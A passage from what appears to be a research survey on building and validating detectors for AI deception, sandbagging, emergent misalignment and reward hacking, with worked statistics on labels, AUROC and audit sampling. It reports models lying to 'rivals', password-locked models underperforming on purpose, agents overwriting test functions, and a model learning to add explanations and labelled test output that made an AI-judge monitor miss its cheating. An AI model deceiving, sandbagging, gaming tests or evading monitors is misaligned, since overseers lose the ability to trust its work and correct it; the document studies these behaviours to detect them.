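Jayabahu measured these rates for several models in a simple game. The "hint" in the table is only a request that the model consider whether revealing the answer is wise.

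| Model and deceptive instruction | Lies under honest instruction | Lies under deceptive instruction | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, standard | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma 2 9B, softened | 0% | 89.0% | 94.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, standard | 11.8% | 68.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5 14B, hint | 0% | 55.3% | 77.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, hint | 0% | 3.8% | 51.9% |

The same kind of label can therefore be perfectly accurate for one model and little better than chance for another. Researchers can check a label's accuracy without training a probe, by judging a sample of answers under each instruction.

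The agreement also equals the AUROC that a perfect lie detector would get against the instruction labels, by the formula given earlier for labels based on two models. With lying rates of 2% and 80%, that AUROC is 0.89, so a probe that separates the two instructions with an AUROC well above 0.89 must be using something besides lying, most likely traces of the instruction itself.

The calculation is different for probes trained on inserted statements, because each statement appears under both prompts. False statements are therefore equally common under each prompt, and the instruction label agrees with "this statement is false" exactly half the time. The probe can learn only how the instruction changes the model's internal state, a change that Natarajan and colleagues call deceptive intent. Intent may be the better target for a safety monitor, but a prompt that asks for a lie doesn't guarantee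 that the model intends one.

Jayabahu also built a version in which the inserted responses stated no value, so none could be a lie. A probe still distinguished the two instructions with an AUROC of 0.989 to 1.000, or 0.66 to 0.95 when tested on new trials and new wordings. A probe can therefore score highly at separating the instructions without any lies in the data.

A better test uses only answers that the model wrote under the deceptive instruction and measures whether the probe scores lies above truthful answers. Jayabahu tried this with five wordings of the instruction, training on four and testing on the fifth. Only two wordings produced at least 25 lies and 25 truthful answers. The final-layer AUROC was 0.607 for one and 0.080 for the other, where the probe usually scored lies below truthful answers. These results give no sign that the probes tracked lying consistently, though two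 wordings are little evidence.

The more accurate the condition labels are, the harder such a test is to run, because only trials where the two labels disagree can show which one the probe follows. To expect 25 disagreements, a team needs about 500 adversarial trials if the labels agree 95% of the time and 2,500 if they agree 99% of the time. If the labels always agree, the test is impossible because there are no disagreements to examine.

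### When two labels coincide in training

Jayabahu's main experiment examines that last case. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, for example by stating that an access flag is set to 1. The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model earns a reward for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It answers with one of two letters whose meaning changes on every trial, so a probe can't succeed by reading the letter.

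The probe should recover the true bit from the model's activations just before the model answers. On every ally trial, the true bit is also the answer the model should give. A probe trained only on ally trials therefore gets the same labels whether it is meant to read the truth or the prescribed answer, and adding more ally trials would not separate the two. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so a probe that follows the prescribed answer ranks trials with a true bit of 0 above those with a true bit of 1, and its AUROCs for the two labels add up to 1.

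Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B by reinforcement learning until it lied on every rival trial in the evaluation. Across three training runs, final-layer probes trained on ally trials predicted the true bit on rival trials with an average AUROC of 0.006. Probes trained on both ally and rival trials scored 1.000 in every run, using the same activations. Someone who saw only the first result might have concluded that the model no longer represented the truth.

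Jayabahu is cautious about what caused the improvement. The mixed probes had about 700 training examples and the others about 350, and only the mixed probes were trained on labeled rival trials. The study did not compare training sets of equal size, so the result shows that the truth was recoverable but not how much of the gain came from separating the two labels. The main experiments also use one game with single-letter answers, and the prompt contains the bit, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt.

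In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. Mixed probes on Gemma 2 9B were at chance up to layer 16 and reached 1.000 in deeper layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But that model had been instructed to lie. Three attempts at reinforcement learning failed to produce a model that lied only to rivals about a bit it had to infer.

Training on coinciding labels can still produce the right probe. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, and for them the ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969. But a team can't tell from ordinary validation which kind of probe it has. In one comparison on Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu trained two probes on ally trials, changing only the system prompt. Both were 100% accurate on held-out ally trials, but they scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rival trials.

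Hard labels assigned by source model create the same coincidence. In the earlier set of 2,000 runs, the labels "cheating" and "written by Gemini 3.8 Flash" match on every run, and they would also match on held-out runs from the same two models.

### How far instruction-trained probes transfer

Despite these problems, probes trained on instructions have sometimes worked well in new situations. According to *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999 on kinds of strategic deception absent from the training data. Natarajan and colleagues mention concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance among the successes. So a probe can learn something useful about deception from a condition label, even though the label describes the prompt.

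Natarajan and colleagues tested the method more widely and got much less consistent results. They used the original pair of prompts to train a probe on Gemma 2 9B and tested it on the model's own responses in ten deception datasets. The mean AUROC was 0.689. The probe scored 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie, but only 0.518 on a sandbagging dataset and 0.374 on a part of MASK that covers facts the model knows. The earlier results came from a different model, which may explain some of the gap because different models write different lies.

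To find out what affects a probe's performance, they trained 2,000 probes with different prompts, facts, layers and choices of tokens. The prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in AUROC, compared with 2.7% for the layer, 2.5% for the facts and 0.6% for the choice of tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, the prompts explained 71.0%. The prompts define the labels in this method, so the definition of the condition mattered far more than the layer or the choice of tokens.

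Prompts aimed at a particular kind of deception often helped. A prompt pair about lying under pressure raised the MASK result from 0.374 to 0.697. Choosing the best such pair for each dataset raised the mean to 0.797, but that choice used the test results. A single pair chosen with 150 labeled responses from three of the datasets reached only 0.721.

Natarajan and colleagues also trained probes on labeled responses from each test dataset. These probes scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the activations contained information that separated the two classes, but the probes trained on instruction labels had not learned to use it. The comparison favors the probes trained on the test datasets, though, because they could also use quirks of each dataset that would not appear elsewhere.

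### Models trained to underperform

Sandbagging is hard to identify by reading answers, so researchers often train a model to underperform unless its prompt contains a password. If the model's scores rise when they supply the password, it has abilities that it doesn't use without it. Researchers can then label every answer given without the password "sandbagging" and every answer given with it "honest effort".

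Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, used such models in a contest at AISI. A red team prepared five models. Two, called Cedar and Oak, were password-locked versions of Llama 3.3 70B, and the other three were harmless. A blue team had to identify the sandbagging models without knowing the passwords. It classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second, when it could also fine-tune the models.

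The contest shows why researchers want condition labels. Cedar had learned to match the output probabilities of a weaker model, and the blue team found nothing suspicious in its transcripts. Someone labeling those answers one at a time would have had no visible evidence to use.

Whether the label is correct also depends on what "sandbagging" means. Oak underperformed on only one test, a set of hacking challenges, where the password raised its accuracy by 13 percentage points. If "sandbagging" means failing a task that the model would otherwise have solved, the label is wrong for about 87% of the answers Oak gave without the password, assuming that locking never turns a failure into a success. If it means answering under a policy of imitating a weaker model, the label is right for all of them. A team needs the first meaning to recover the true answers, but the second may be enough for deciding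 whether to trust the model's score.

A detector trained on these labels could learn to detect the fine-tuning instead of the sandbagging. If the training data compares a locked model with the original, every habit that the fine-tuning added predicts the label. In their study of reward hacking, Wilhelm and colleagues partly guarded against this by also fine-tuning a control version, but the two versions still learned from different texts. Comparing one locked model with and without its password keeps the weights the same, but the detector can then rely on the password, which appears in the prompts of only one class.

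Taylor and colleagues used the locked models to test probes, not to train them, so the contest is only indirect evidence about this risk. But it shows that habits learned in fine-tuning can trigger a deception probe. The red team trained both Oak and the harmless model Baobab to overuse double negatives and to repeat the options in multiple-choice questions. Both habits caused many false alarms in probes trained on honest and dishonest instructions. The blue team could see what caused the false alarms but had no clean way to correct for them.

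The same kind of probe worked on Cedar, giving higher scores without the password than with it, and higher scores than on the original Llama model. Fine-tuning can't explain the first difference, because the weights were the same, though the password's text might have contributed. The difference remained when Taylor and colleagues controlled for whether the answers were correct, so the probe was not just detecting mistakes. In tic-tac-toe, however, it tended to give higher deception scores when Cedar played correctly than when it blundered. A probe like this may therefore help identify a sandbagging model but be wrong about which games it sandbagged.

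The probes failed on Oak, whose scores did not rise when the password was missing. After the contest, Taylor and colleagues trained new probes on transcripts in which Llama 3.1 8B had followed instructions to sandbag. The new probes again gave Cedar higher scores without its password and showed no difference for Oak. Both sets of probes therefore worked on only one of the two models, although the models had similar training. Two models from one base are too few to estimate how often such probes work.

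### Misaligned models and misaligned responses

A measurement can separate misaligned models from aligned ones without identifying misaligned responses. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into many separate features, to find features that had become more active after the fine-tuning. One responds most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature.

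Among the models examined, the average change in this feature over 44 test prompts perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, and even one prompt could reportedly be enough. Strengthening the feature in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the misaligned models made such answers less common, so the feature is more than a by-product of fine-tuning.

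Two further results show why the model-level finding can't simply be used to label individual responses. The feature rose noticeably when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the resulting models gave no misaligned answers on the standard test. It also rose in a model trained to game coding tasks, which gave no misaligned answers on the same test either. Wang and colleagues see this as a possible early warning, which could help a developer decide whether to investigate a model. But if a team labeled all of those models' test answers "misaligned" because the feature had risen, every label would be wrong by the study's grading.

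*Metaphors are a Source of Cross-Domain Misalignment of Large Reasoning Models* uses a similar search for features but trains its detector on labels for individual responses. An AI grader rated each answer's harmfulness on a five-level scale, and the top two levels counted as misaligned. The detector is a logistic regression trained on 100 queries, half of which had led to misaligned answers. It uses the model's activations from before the model answers. On another 100 queries, also evenly split, it was right 75% of the time with 10 features and 80% with 50.

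These figures don't show that labels for single responses produce worse detectors, because telling two models apart on average is an easier task and the two studies used different models and tests. The 80% figure is also uncertain by about 8 points either way, and it comes from a test with unusually many misaligned answers. If 5% of answers were misaligned and the detector were 80% accurate on both aligned and misaligned answers, only 17% of its alarms would be correct. The detector also makes its prediction before the answer exists, so it may partly be detecting the kinds of question that tend to produce misaligned answers.

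### Hallucination datasets with a visible source

Research on hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported, shows that the way a dataset is built can make individual labels close to group labels. Many datasets pair a correct answer with a false one written for the dataset. Each answer's label is usually right, but it also corresponds to how the answer was produced, so a detector can learn to recognize the way false answers were written.

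*PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) measured this with a control that uses only the overlap in wording between the hallucinated and the reference answers, with no access to a model's activations or probabilities. The table gives the control's AUROC on six datasets.

| Dataset | Source of the answers | AUROC of the text-only control |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Prepared pairs | 0.98 |
| Legal questions | Prepared answers | 0.89 |
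| MedHallu | Prepared pairs | 0.71 |
| TruthfulQA | Prepared pairs | 0.69 |
| RAGTruth | Freely generated | about 0.50 |
| HaluBench | Freely generated | about 0.50 |

The control's score explained 81% of the variance in how well other detection methods did on the first four datasets, but 8% on the last two. A high AUROC on HaluEval is therefore weak evidence that a probe has found any internal sign of hallucination.

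Hussain and Kantarcioglu compared 22 methods and found that most were near chance on freely generated answers. Two kinds of probe trained on individual labels reached about 0.91 on HaluBench, whose labels come from an automated judge. On RAGTruth, which human experts labeled, every method scored between 0.43 and 0.57. Training on individual labels therefore doesn't guarantee a working detector, at least when there are few labels. RAGTruth had only about 400 training examples, and one of the probes had 49,164 inputs.

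### Moving a detector from one model to another

A detector that works on several models could reduce the need for group labels, because one set of individually labeled responses would serve them all. Two studies of hallucination detectors seem to disagree about whether such a detector is possible. In *CHORD*, Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on one model's activations and applied them to another's. Across five pairs of models, the AUROC was between 0.47 and 0.52. Features based on how the activations of different tokens relate to each other raised it to between 0.62 and 0.67, but a method that needs no training scored about 0.75.

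Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, found much better transfer. They trained a detector on each of five models and tested it on text from the others. Its AUROC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUROC on text from its own model.

Deng and colleagues applied a detector to the activations of a model it had not been trained on. Obeso and colleagues instead had the detector's own model read the other model's text, so the detector always received the kind of activations it was trained on. This difference probably explains most of the disagreement, although the two teams also used different labels and tasks.

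The choice between these designs matters a great deal when responses are labeled by source model. If a probe uses each model's own activations, it should identify the source very easily, because activations differ so much between models. Running all the responses through a single model removes that clue, though differences in writing style remain.

The second design also allows individual labels from one model's text to be used to train a detector for another model. Obeso and colleagues trained a detector for Mistral Small 24B on labeled text from Llama 3.1 8B, and its AUROC was within 0.02 of that of a detector trained on Mistral's own text. Claude produced the labels by checking each name, date or citation with web searches. A person agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a test with planted errors, the procedure found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items. These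 labels are noisy too, but each depends on the item itself, so labels can differ within a single response.

### Random errors in a reward-hacking monitor

The damage that label errors do depends on which outputs are mislabeled. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, provide evidence from training. They trained the small model Qwen3 4B on programming problems that it could either solve or cheat on by overwriting the function that runs the tests. A monitor penalized responses it classified as cheating.

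Some of the monitors were real, either probes or AI judges. Others were simulated by taking the correct label for each response and flipping labels at random until 90%, 70% or 50% were right. Among the simulated monitors, higher accuracy led to less cheating and better programming. The 90% and 70% versions matched or outperformed real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. With the basic probe and judge, most runs still ended in cheating.

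The rewards help explain the effect of the monitor's accuracy. Passing the tests earned 3.0 points, code that compiled earned 0.5, and a flag subtracted 3.0. The model could solve about 35% of the problems when cheating began to spread. Wong and colleagues give the expected rewards for the 90% monitor, and the same calculation works for the other monitors.

| Monitor | Expected reward for cheating | Expected reward for an honest attempt |
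|---|---|---|
| None | 3.50 | 1.55 |
| 50% accurate | 2.00 | 0.05 |
| 70% accurate | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| 90% accurate | 0.80 | 1.25 |

With these figures, honest attempts earn more reward than cheating only if the monitor is more than 82.5% accurate. A 50% accurate monitor lowers both rewards by the same amount, so the advantage of cheating is unchanged. Surprisingly, the 70% accurate monitor was no worse than the real monitors, even though cheating should still earn more reward under it.

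Wong and colleagues attribute this to the pattern of the errors. Real monitors make systematic mistakes that the model can learn to exploit, while random flips give it nothing to learn. When an AI judge was the monitor, 29% of cheating responses had an explanation after the code and 21% printed labeled test cases, compared with 5% for each in training without a monitor. Both features made the judge less likely to notice the cheating. In the runs they examined, the judge's accuracy on the model's responses fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that the model had never trained against fell by 30% to 34%.

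Errors in group labels are systematic. The hard labels for Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6.2 Astra are right for 81% of runs, an accuracy between those of the two better simulated monitors. They are wrong for every honest Gemini run and every cheating GPT run, and right for all the others. Random errors at the same rate would mislabel 19% of every kind of run, so most similar runs would still have the correct label, and a classifier with enough data could recover it.

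A monitor trained on such labels could fail in two ways during reinforcement learning. First, all the responses would come from the model being trained, so a monitor that mainly recognized the source would give them similar penalties. The training method that Wong and colleagues used compares responses to the same prompt, so similar penalties would largely cancel out. Second, if the penalties did differ, the model could lower them by writing more like the "safe" source model while continuing to cheat. Nobody has run this experiment with group labels, and the existing experiment covers only one small model. Still, the simulated accuracies are best read as an optimistic limit for group labels, because the errors in those labels are at least as systematic as those of the real monitors that the model learned to evade.

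## Checking and correcting a detector trained on model-level labels

A detector trained on model-level labels can do very well in the usual test and still be unable to tell a model's bad responses from its good ones. Several checks reveal this fault, but nearly all need some per-response labels. A team with such labels can also use them to correct its estimate of how often each model misbehaves, or to retrain the detector.

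### Why pooled tests hide the fault

The earlier example had 1,000 runs by Gemini 3.8 Flash, of which 628 cheated, and 1,000 by GPT-6.2 Astra, of which 8 cheated. A classifier that recognizes only the source model had an AUROC of 1 against the model labels and 0.86 against correct labels. The 0.86 comes from comparing each of the 636 cheating runs with each of the 1,364 honest ones, which makes 867,504 pairs.

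| Cheating run | Honest run | Pairs | Classifier's ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | GPT | 622,976 | Right |
| GPT | Gemini | 2,976 | Wrong |
| Gemini | Gemini | 233,616 | Tie |
| GPT | GPT | 7,936 | Tie |

Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (622,976 + 120,776) / 867,504, or 0.86. Within either model, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5.

Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the general relation as

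pooled AUROC = λ × within-group AUROC + (1 − λ) × between-group AUROC

where λ is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same group. Here λ is only 28%. A detector that ignored the source and ranked 85% of pairs correctly, both within and across models, would be far more useful than the source classifier but would get a slightly lower pooled score. Adding models makes matters worse. With 1,000 runs from each of the five models in the earlier calculations, λ falls to 13%, and a classifier that knows only the source still scores 0.86.

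In Bulut's study, the groups are mathematics problems. Earlier studies had reported that a probe could predict from the start of a model's reasoning whether its answer would be right. Bulut reconstructed the closest of these results and got a pooled AUROC of 0.849 after four tokens. Among attempts at the same problem, the AUROC was 0.496, about chance, so the probe had apparently learned which problems were hard.

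### Scoring each model separately

The most direct check is to compute the AUROC on one model's runs at a time. This requires correctly labeled examples of both good and bad behavior from each model, and bad examples are hard to get from a model that rarely misbehaves. For a detector at chance, the standard error of the AUROC is about 0.02 on Gemini's 1,000 runs but 0.10 on GPT's, because only eight GPT runs cheated. An AUROC of 0.65 on GPT's runs would therefore be very little evidence that the detector does better than chance on them.

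A classifier can also get a good within-model score through another shortcut, recognizing the scenario. If Gemini always cheated in some scenarios and never in others, this classifier would get a perfect score on Gemini's runs without detecting any sign of cheating. Comparing repeated runs of one model in one scenario removes this shortcut too, but it works only where the model cheats in some runs but not others.

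Within-model AUROCs don't measure whether one cutoff suits every model. *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?* (2026) notes that an average of within-group AUROCs leaves out comparisons across groups, so it is the right measure only if people rank examples within each group. A detector could rank each model's runs perfectly but give all Gemini runs scores above 0.5 and all GPT runs scores below it. Its within-model AUROC would be 1 for both models, and its pooled AUROC would be 0.997. With a cutoff of 0.5, it would flag all 372 honest Gemini runs and miss all eight cheating GPT runs. A team should therefore also report, for each model, how many cheating runs the detector catches and how many honest runs it flags at the planned cutoff.

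*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of AUROC for language models prompted to detect reward hacking. Its groups are six public datasets rather than source models.

| Detector | Pooled AUROC | Average AUROC per dataset | Honest responses flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 0.943 | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 0.951 | 2.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 0.933 | 6.4% |
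| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 0.857 | 35.3% |

The differences are small, as expected for detectors that weren't trained on dataset labels. Pooling lowers the score for GPT-5 Nano, so it doesn't always inflate AUROC. The average also doesn't show that detectors did worse on long agent runs. For the four strongest detectors with results on all six datasets, accuracy was 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points lower on the two datasets of such runs than on the other four.

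### Leaving one model out

In leave-one-model-out testing, a team trains the detector on every source model except one, tests it on the held-out model, and repeats this for each model. The detector can't have memorized the style of a model it wasn't trained on. The test still needs individual labels for the held-out model's responses, because they all share the same model-level label.

The held-out model may resemble one in the training set. Classifiers have trouble distinguishing models from the same family, so leaving out Gemini 4 Neon while training on Gemini 3.8 Flash may remove little of what the two models share. Leaving out all of a developer's models is a stricter test. Prompts can leak as well. Quan and colleagues found that several datasets use the same prompt for both a cheating and an honest response, so a random split can put that prompt in both the training and test data. They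 kept identical prompts on the same side of the split. A team that gave every model the same tasks would have to hold out tasks as well as models.

Quan and colleagues held out each of their six datasets in turn and found that training improved a detector's average AUROC on five of them. This is encouraging evidence that detectors can transfer to new sources, but the training labels described individual responses. No published study appears to have run this test on a detector trained with models' safety scores.

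### A baseline that sees only the source

A source-only baseline is a classifier that uses only the name of the model that wrote the response. The team scores it on the same correct labels as the detector. The best such baseline ranks the models by their share of bad responses, and *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs* (2026) proves that no scorer that uses only the group (here, the model) can get a higher AUROC. In the two-model example, this ceiling is the 0.86 calculated above. A detector with a pooled AUROC of 0.86 therefore does no better than a baseline that uses only the model names in the company's logs.

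Yang and colleagues audited emotion descriptions and found that a baseline using only the name of the generating model scored 65.5, almost as high as the fine-tuned judges. A baseline using only length scored 56.1. When they shuffled the names among the descriptions, the first baseline's score fell to 47.3, which confirmed that it depended on the names.

A detector can match the baseline without relying on the source, as the source-blind detector with an AUROC of 0.85 shows. A fairer test is to add the detector's score to the baseline and measure the improvement. Bulut did this for early signals of success in mathematics, using a baseline that knew only the problem and the model. The AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.85, with a 95% interval of −0.054 to +0.167 for the gain. The signals may have added nothing, or a moderate amount that the test was too small to confirm.

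Medical researchers have a related check for data with several recordings of each patient. *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures* (2017) uses shuffled labels to test whether a classifier recognizes the patient instead of the disease, and warns that a quick approximation of the test can miss the problem.

### Cases that contradict the model's record

A source-only classifier misclassifies every honest Gemini run and every cheating GPT run, so scoring a detector on only these 380 runs is a strict test of whether it relies on the source. The source-only classifier gets an AUROC of 0 on them, while a detector that ignores the source should do as well as it does on other runs.

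On this test, Yang and colleagues' fine-tuned judges scored well below random guessing. Judges that had not been trained on the preference labels did better but still favored the usual winner. One chose it in 64% of the pairs in which people had preferred the other description.

A high score on these cases can be as misleading as a low one, so the team needs to read it alongside the overall score. When Yang and colleagues removed the source cue from their audio-visual reward model, it scored 58.4 on the contradicting pairs but only 46.2 on all pairs. The model had started to lean against the usual winner instead of learning to judge content. In the two-model example, a classifier that labeled every GPT run cheating and every Gemini run honest would get a perfect score on the 380 runs but a pooled AUROC of 0.14.

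Grading errors are also concentrated in these cases. Suppose a grader catches all eight cheating GPT runs but wrongly flags 1% of the 992 honest ones. About ten of the eighteen flagged runs would then be honest, and a detector that correctly passed those ten would be marked wrong on them. A person should check such cases before anyone draws conclusions from them.

### How many responses to audit

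If a team labels all Gemini runs "cheating", a random audit can estimate the label error. For a 95% interval of plus or minus e, the number of responses to read is

n = 1.96² × q(1 − q) / e²

where q is the expected error. With an error of 37.2% and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 359. Halving the margin would take about 1,440 responses. If the team cares only about its 1,000 stored runs, and not about future ones, 265 are enough for the 5-point margin.

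The same audit is nearly useless for GPT-6.2 Astra. We would expect only three of 360 runs to involve cheating, and there is a 6% chance of finding none. Reading all 1,000 runs would turn up about eight cases. To collect 100 cases by random sampling, we would have to read about 12,500 runs.

Targeted sampling finds rare behavior faster than random sampling. Suppose a team has 20,000 GPT runs, 160 of which involve cheating, and a crude screen flags 1,000 runs that include 120 of the 160. If the team reads 500 flagged runs and 500 of the 19,000 others, it can expect to find 60 cases of cheating in the first group and about one in the second. In a random sample of 1,000 runs, it could expect to find eight.

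These 61 runs overstate how common cheating is, so the team must weight each one by the inverse of its chance of selection. That chance was 1 in 2 for flagged runs and 1 in 38 for the rest. The estimated number of cheating runs is 60 × 2 + 1 × 38 = 158, close to the true 160. But the estimate depends heavily on the one run with a weight of 38. It would have been 120 if the team had found no cheating in the unflagged runs it read, and 196 if it had found two cases. The standard error of the cheating rate is about 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.27 for a random sample. Targeting therefore helps much more with finding examples to train and test on than with measuring a rate. If the team reads none of the unflagged runs, weighting cannot account for the cheating that the screen missed.

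In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) give a formula that combines this weighting with a judge's predictions, but they leave it for future work and test only random samples.

### Errors in the audit labels

The reliability of an audit depends on the accuracy of its labels. In *BenchShield* (2026), a language model judged whether agents had hacked their reward, using the task description, the agent's transcript and the reported outcome. On 40 runs, its accuracy was 36.4%. By majority vote over three attempts, it missed 65% of the hacking runs and flagged 62.5% of the legitimate ones. This conflicts with *RH-Detect*, where the best detectors were more than 93% accurate from transcripts. The *BenchShield* sample is small, and its labels are also based on the grader's source code and records of what reached the reward, so some of its exploits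 may not be visible in a transcript. Auditors of agent runs should have those records too.

Using one AI judge for an entire audit makes the results look more certain than they are. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed three judges' verdicts on 141 responses to a safety benchmark. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated score, and the judges' disagreement about particular responses accounted for another 16.7%. In this application and another on political ideology, conventional standard errors were 53% to 70% too small. Grading more responses with the same judge doesn't reduce this error. Using three judges and three wordings of the prompt would cut the standard error of the safety score by 49%, at nine times the cost. Some human labels would still be necessary, because averaging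 judges can't remove a mistake they all share.

### Correcting the rate

A team may want to know how often a model cheats when it has only a detector's flags. The Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for medical screening, converts the share of flagged runs into an estimate of the true rate:

true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

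The hypothetical judge from earlier, with a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.6, flagged 43% of model A's outputs. The formula gives (0.43 + 0.6 − 1) / 0.3, which is the correct 10%. Dividing by 0.3, the judge's Youden's J, makes any sampling error in the flag rate more than three times as large. The correction does not change the individual flags, and 84% of those on model A are still wrong.

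*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested the formula on votes from Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human labels to estimate GPT-4.1-mini's sensitivity and specificity. The 95% intervals for six models' win rates were 18 to 27 percentage points wide and contained the true value in 95% to 99% of trials. The paper also shows how to divide the labeling effort between positive and negative examples. A judge with low and equal error rates that flags 10% of outputs needs about nine negative examples for each positive one.

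Using human labels to calibrate a judge is not always better than averaging them. Lee and colleagues derive the break-even accuracy for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and unlimited outputs to grade. By their formula, the judge must be at least 86% accurate on both cheating and non-cheating runs to help with a model that cheats 62.8% of the time, and more than 99.2% accurate for one that cheats 0.8% of the time. On Chatbot Arena, none of the seven judges they tested met the break-even condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

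The correction formula fails when a detector only identifies which model produced a run. Calibrated on the pooled 2,000 runs, the source-only classifier looks good, with a sensitivity of 98.7% and a specificity of 72.7%. But it flags all of Gemini's runs and none of GPT's, so the formula gives impossible cheating rates of 102% for Gemini and −38% for GPT. Calibrating on each model separately doesn't help, because J is then zero and the formula divides by J.

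Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a milder version of this failure in real data. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. But the judge, Mistral Large, was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. Its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with a single calibration widened that gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Fiedler recommends calibrating the judge separately on each model and reporting J for each, along with the difference.

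Prediction-powered inference (PPI) avoids the division. It takes the detector's flag rate on all runs and adds the average error that auditors find in a random sample:

true rate = flag rate on unaudited runs + (audited cheating rate − flag rate on audited runs)

Suppose a detector flags 48.0% of 10,000 unaudited Gemini runs. Auditors read another 360 runs and find cheating in 62.5% of them, while the detector flags 48.3% of the same 360. The estimated cheating rate is 48.0 + 62.5 − 48.3 = 62.2%. The PPI++ refinement starts from the audited rate and adds only a fraction of the difference between the two flag rates. The fraction is smaller when the detector's flags are less predictive of cheating within that model. For a source-only classifier, the fraction is zero, so the estimate is the audited rate.

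Chen and colleagues compared these methods on three pairs of chat models, using 10% of the human votes and a target of 90% coverage. PPI++ intervals had about the right coverage and were 0.27 to 0.30 wide, compared with 0.76 to 0.96 for Rogan–Gladen. In some cases, intervals from the judges' raw verdicts never contained the true value. But the usual formula gives an interval about 0.25 wide from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so these weak judges seem to have added little or no precision. In Fiedler's biology test, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8.

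Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan–Gladen because, unlike PPI, it remains correct when the share of positives differs between the calibration runs and the runs under study. But it requires the judge's error rates to be the same in both sets, and they aren't when a detector recognizes which model produced a run. A team that can audit a random sample of each model's own runs therefore has good reason to choose PPI++. Both methods produce one rate per model, which is a better model-level score but gives no more information than the original score about which runs were bad.

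### Using the rate alongside some individual labels

A model's known cheating rate can still help train the detector if some runs also have individual labels. The team can train the detector on the audited runs and add a penalty when its average score over all of a model's runs differs from that model's rate. The team can also use the rate to fill in missing labels. If auditors have read 360 of Gemini's 1,000 runs and found 225 that cheated, a rate of 62.8% implies 403 more among the other 640. The team can label the 403 highest-scoring of those 640 runs "cheating", retrain, and repeat.

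The rate determines how many of a model's runs get the label, and the team has to use audited runs to determine which ones. The audit must include good and bad runs from the same model, because a detector that only recognizes which model produced a run can also match the rate. The team should take the rate from its own audit where it can, since a published rate may not hold for its prompts.

Individual labels matter because the constraint alone can give poor results when groups are large. Ma and colleagues filled in labels for groups of images in this way, but started with no individual labels. On MiniImageNet, a set of images in 100 categories, accuracy fell from 66.9% with groups of 16 to 19.0% with groups of 128, while training on individual labels gave 74.0%. On the easier CIFAR-10, accuracy was still 94.5% with groups of 128. No known published test combines models' safety rates with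 a few labeled responses. The closest is the 2019 news contest, where teams that used individually labeled articles to filter publisher labels did better than teams that used publisher labels alone.

### Tasks on which success proves cheating

Some tasks supply a label for each run without an auditor. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters the tests in programming problems so that they contradict the written instructions. One kind of alteration changes a test's expected answer, for example from 2 to 3. Another makes two tests require different answers to the same input. The agent is told to follow the instructions and leave the tests alone, so any run that passes must have broken the rules.

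Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the alterations. For the larger software tasks, Zhong and colleagues checked that neither the original correct solution nor an untouched program could pass. They removed the tasks that failed this check, which were 8.8% of one kind of altered task and 3.4% of the other. They had no standard solutions for checking the shorter problems.

GPT-5 passed 54% of the 349 software tasks with conflicting tests, which gives about 188 cheating runs and 160 failed runs for comparison. Because all of them come from one model under one set of instructions, a detector trained on these labels can't succeed by recognizing the source. The failed runs are less certain to be honest, because an agent may have tried to cheat without success. Giving agents the option to stop and report a faulty task might produce cleaner honest examples. With that option, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54%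 to 9%.

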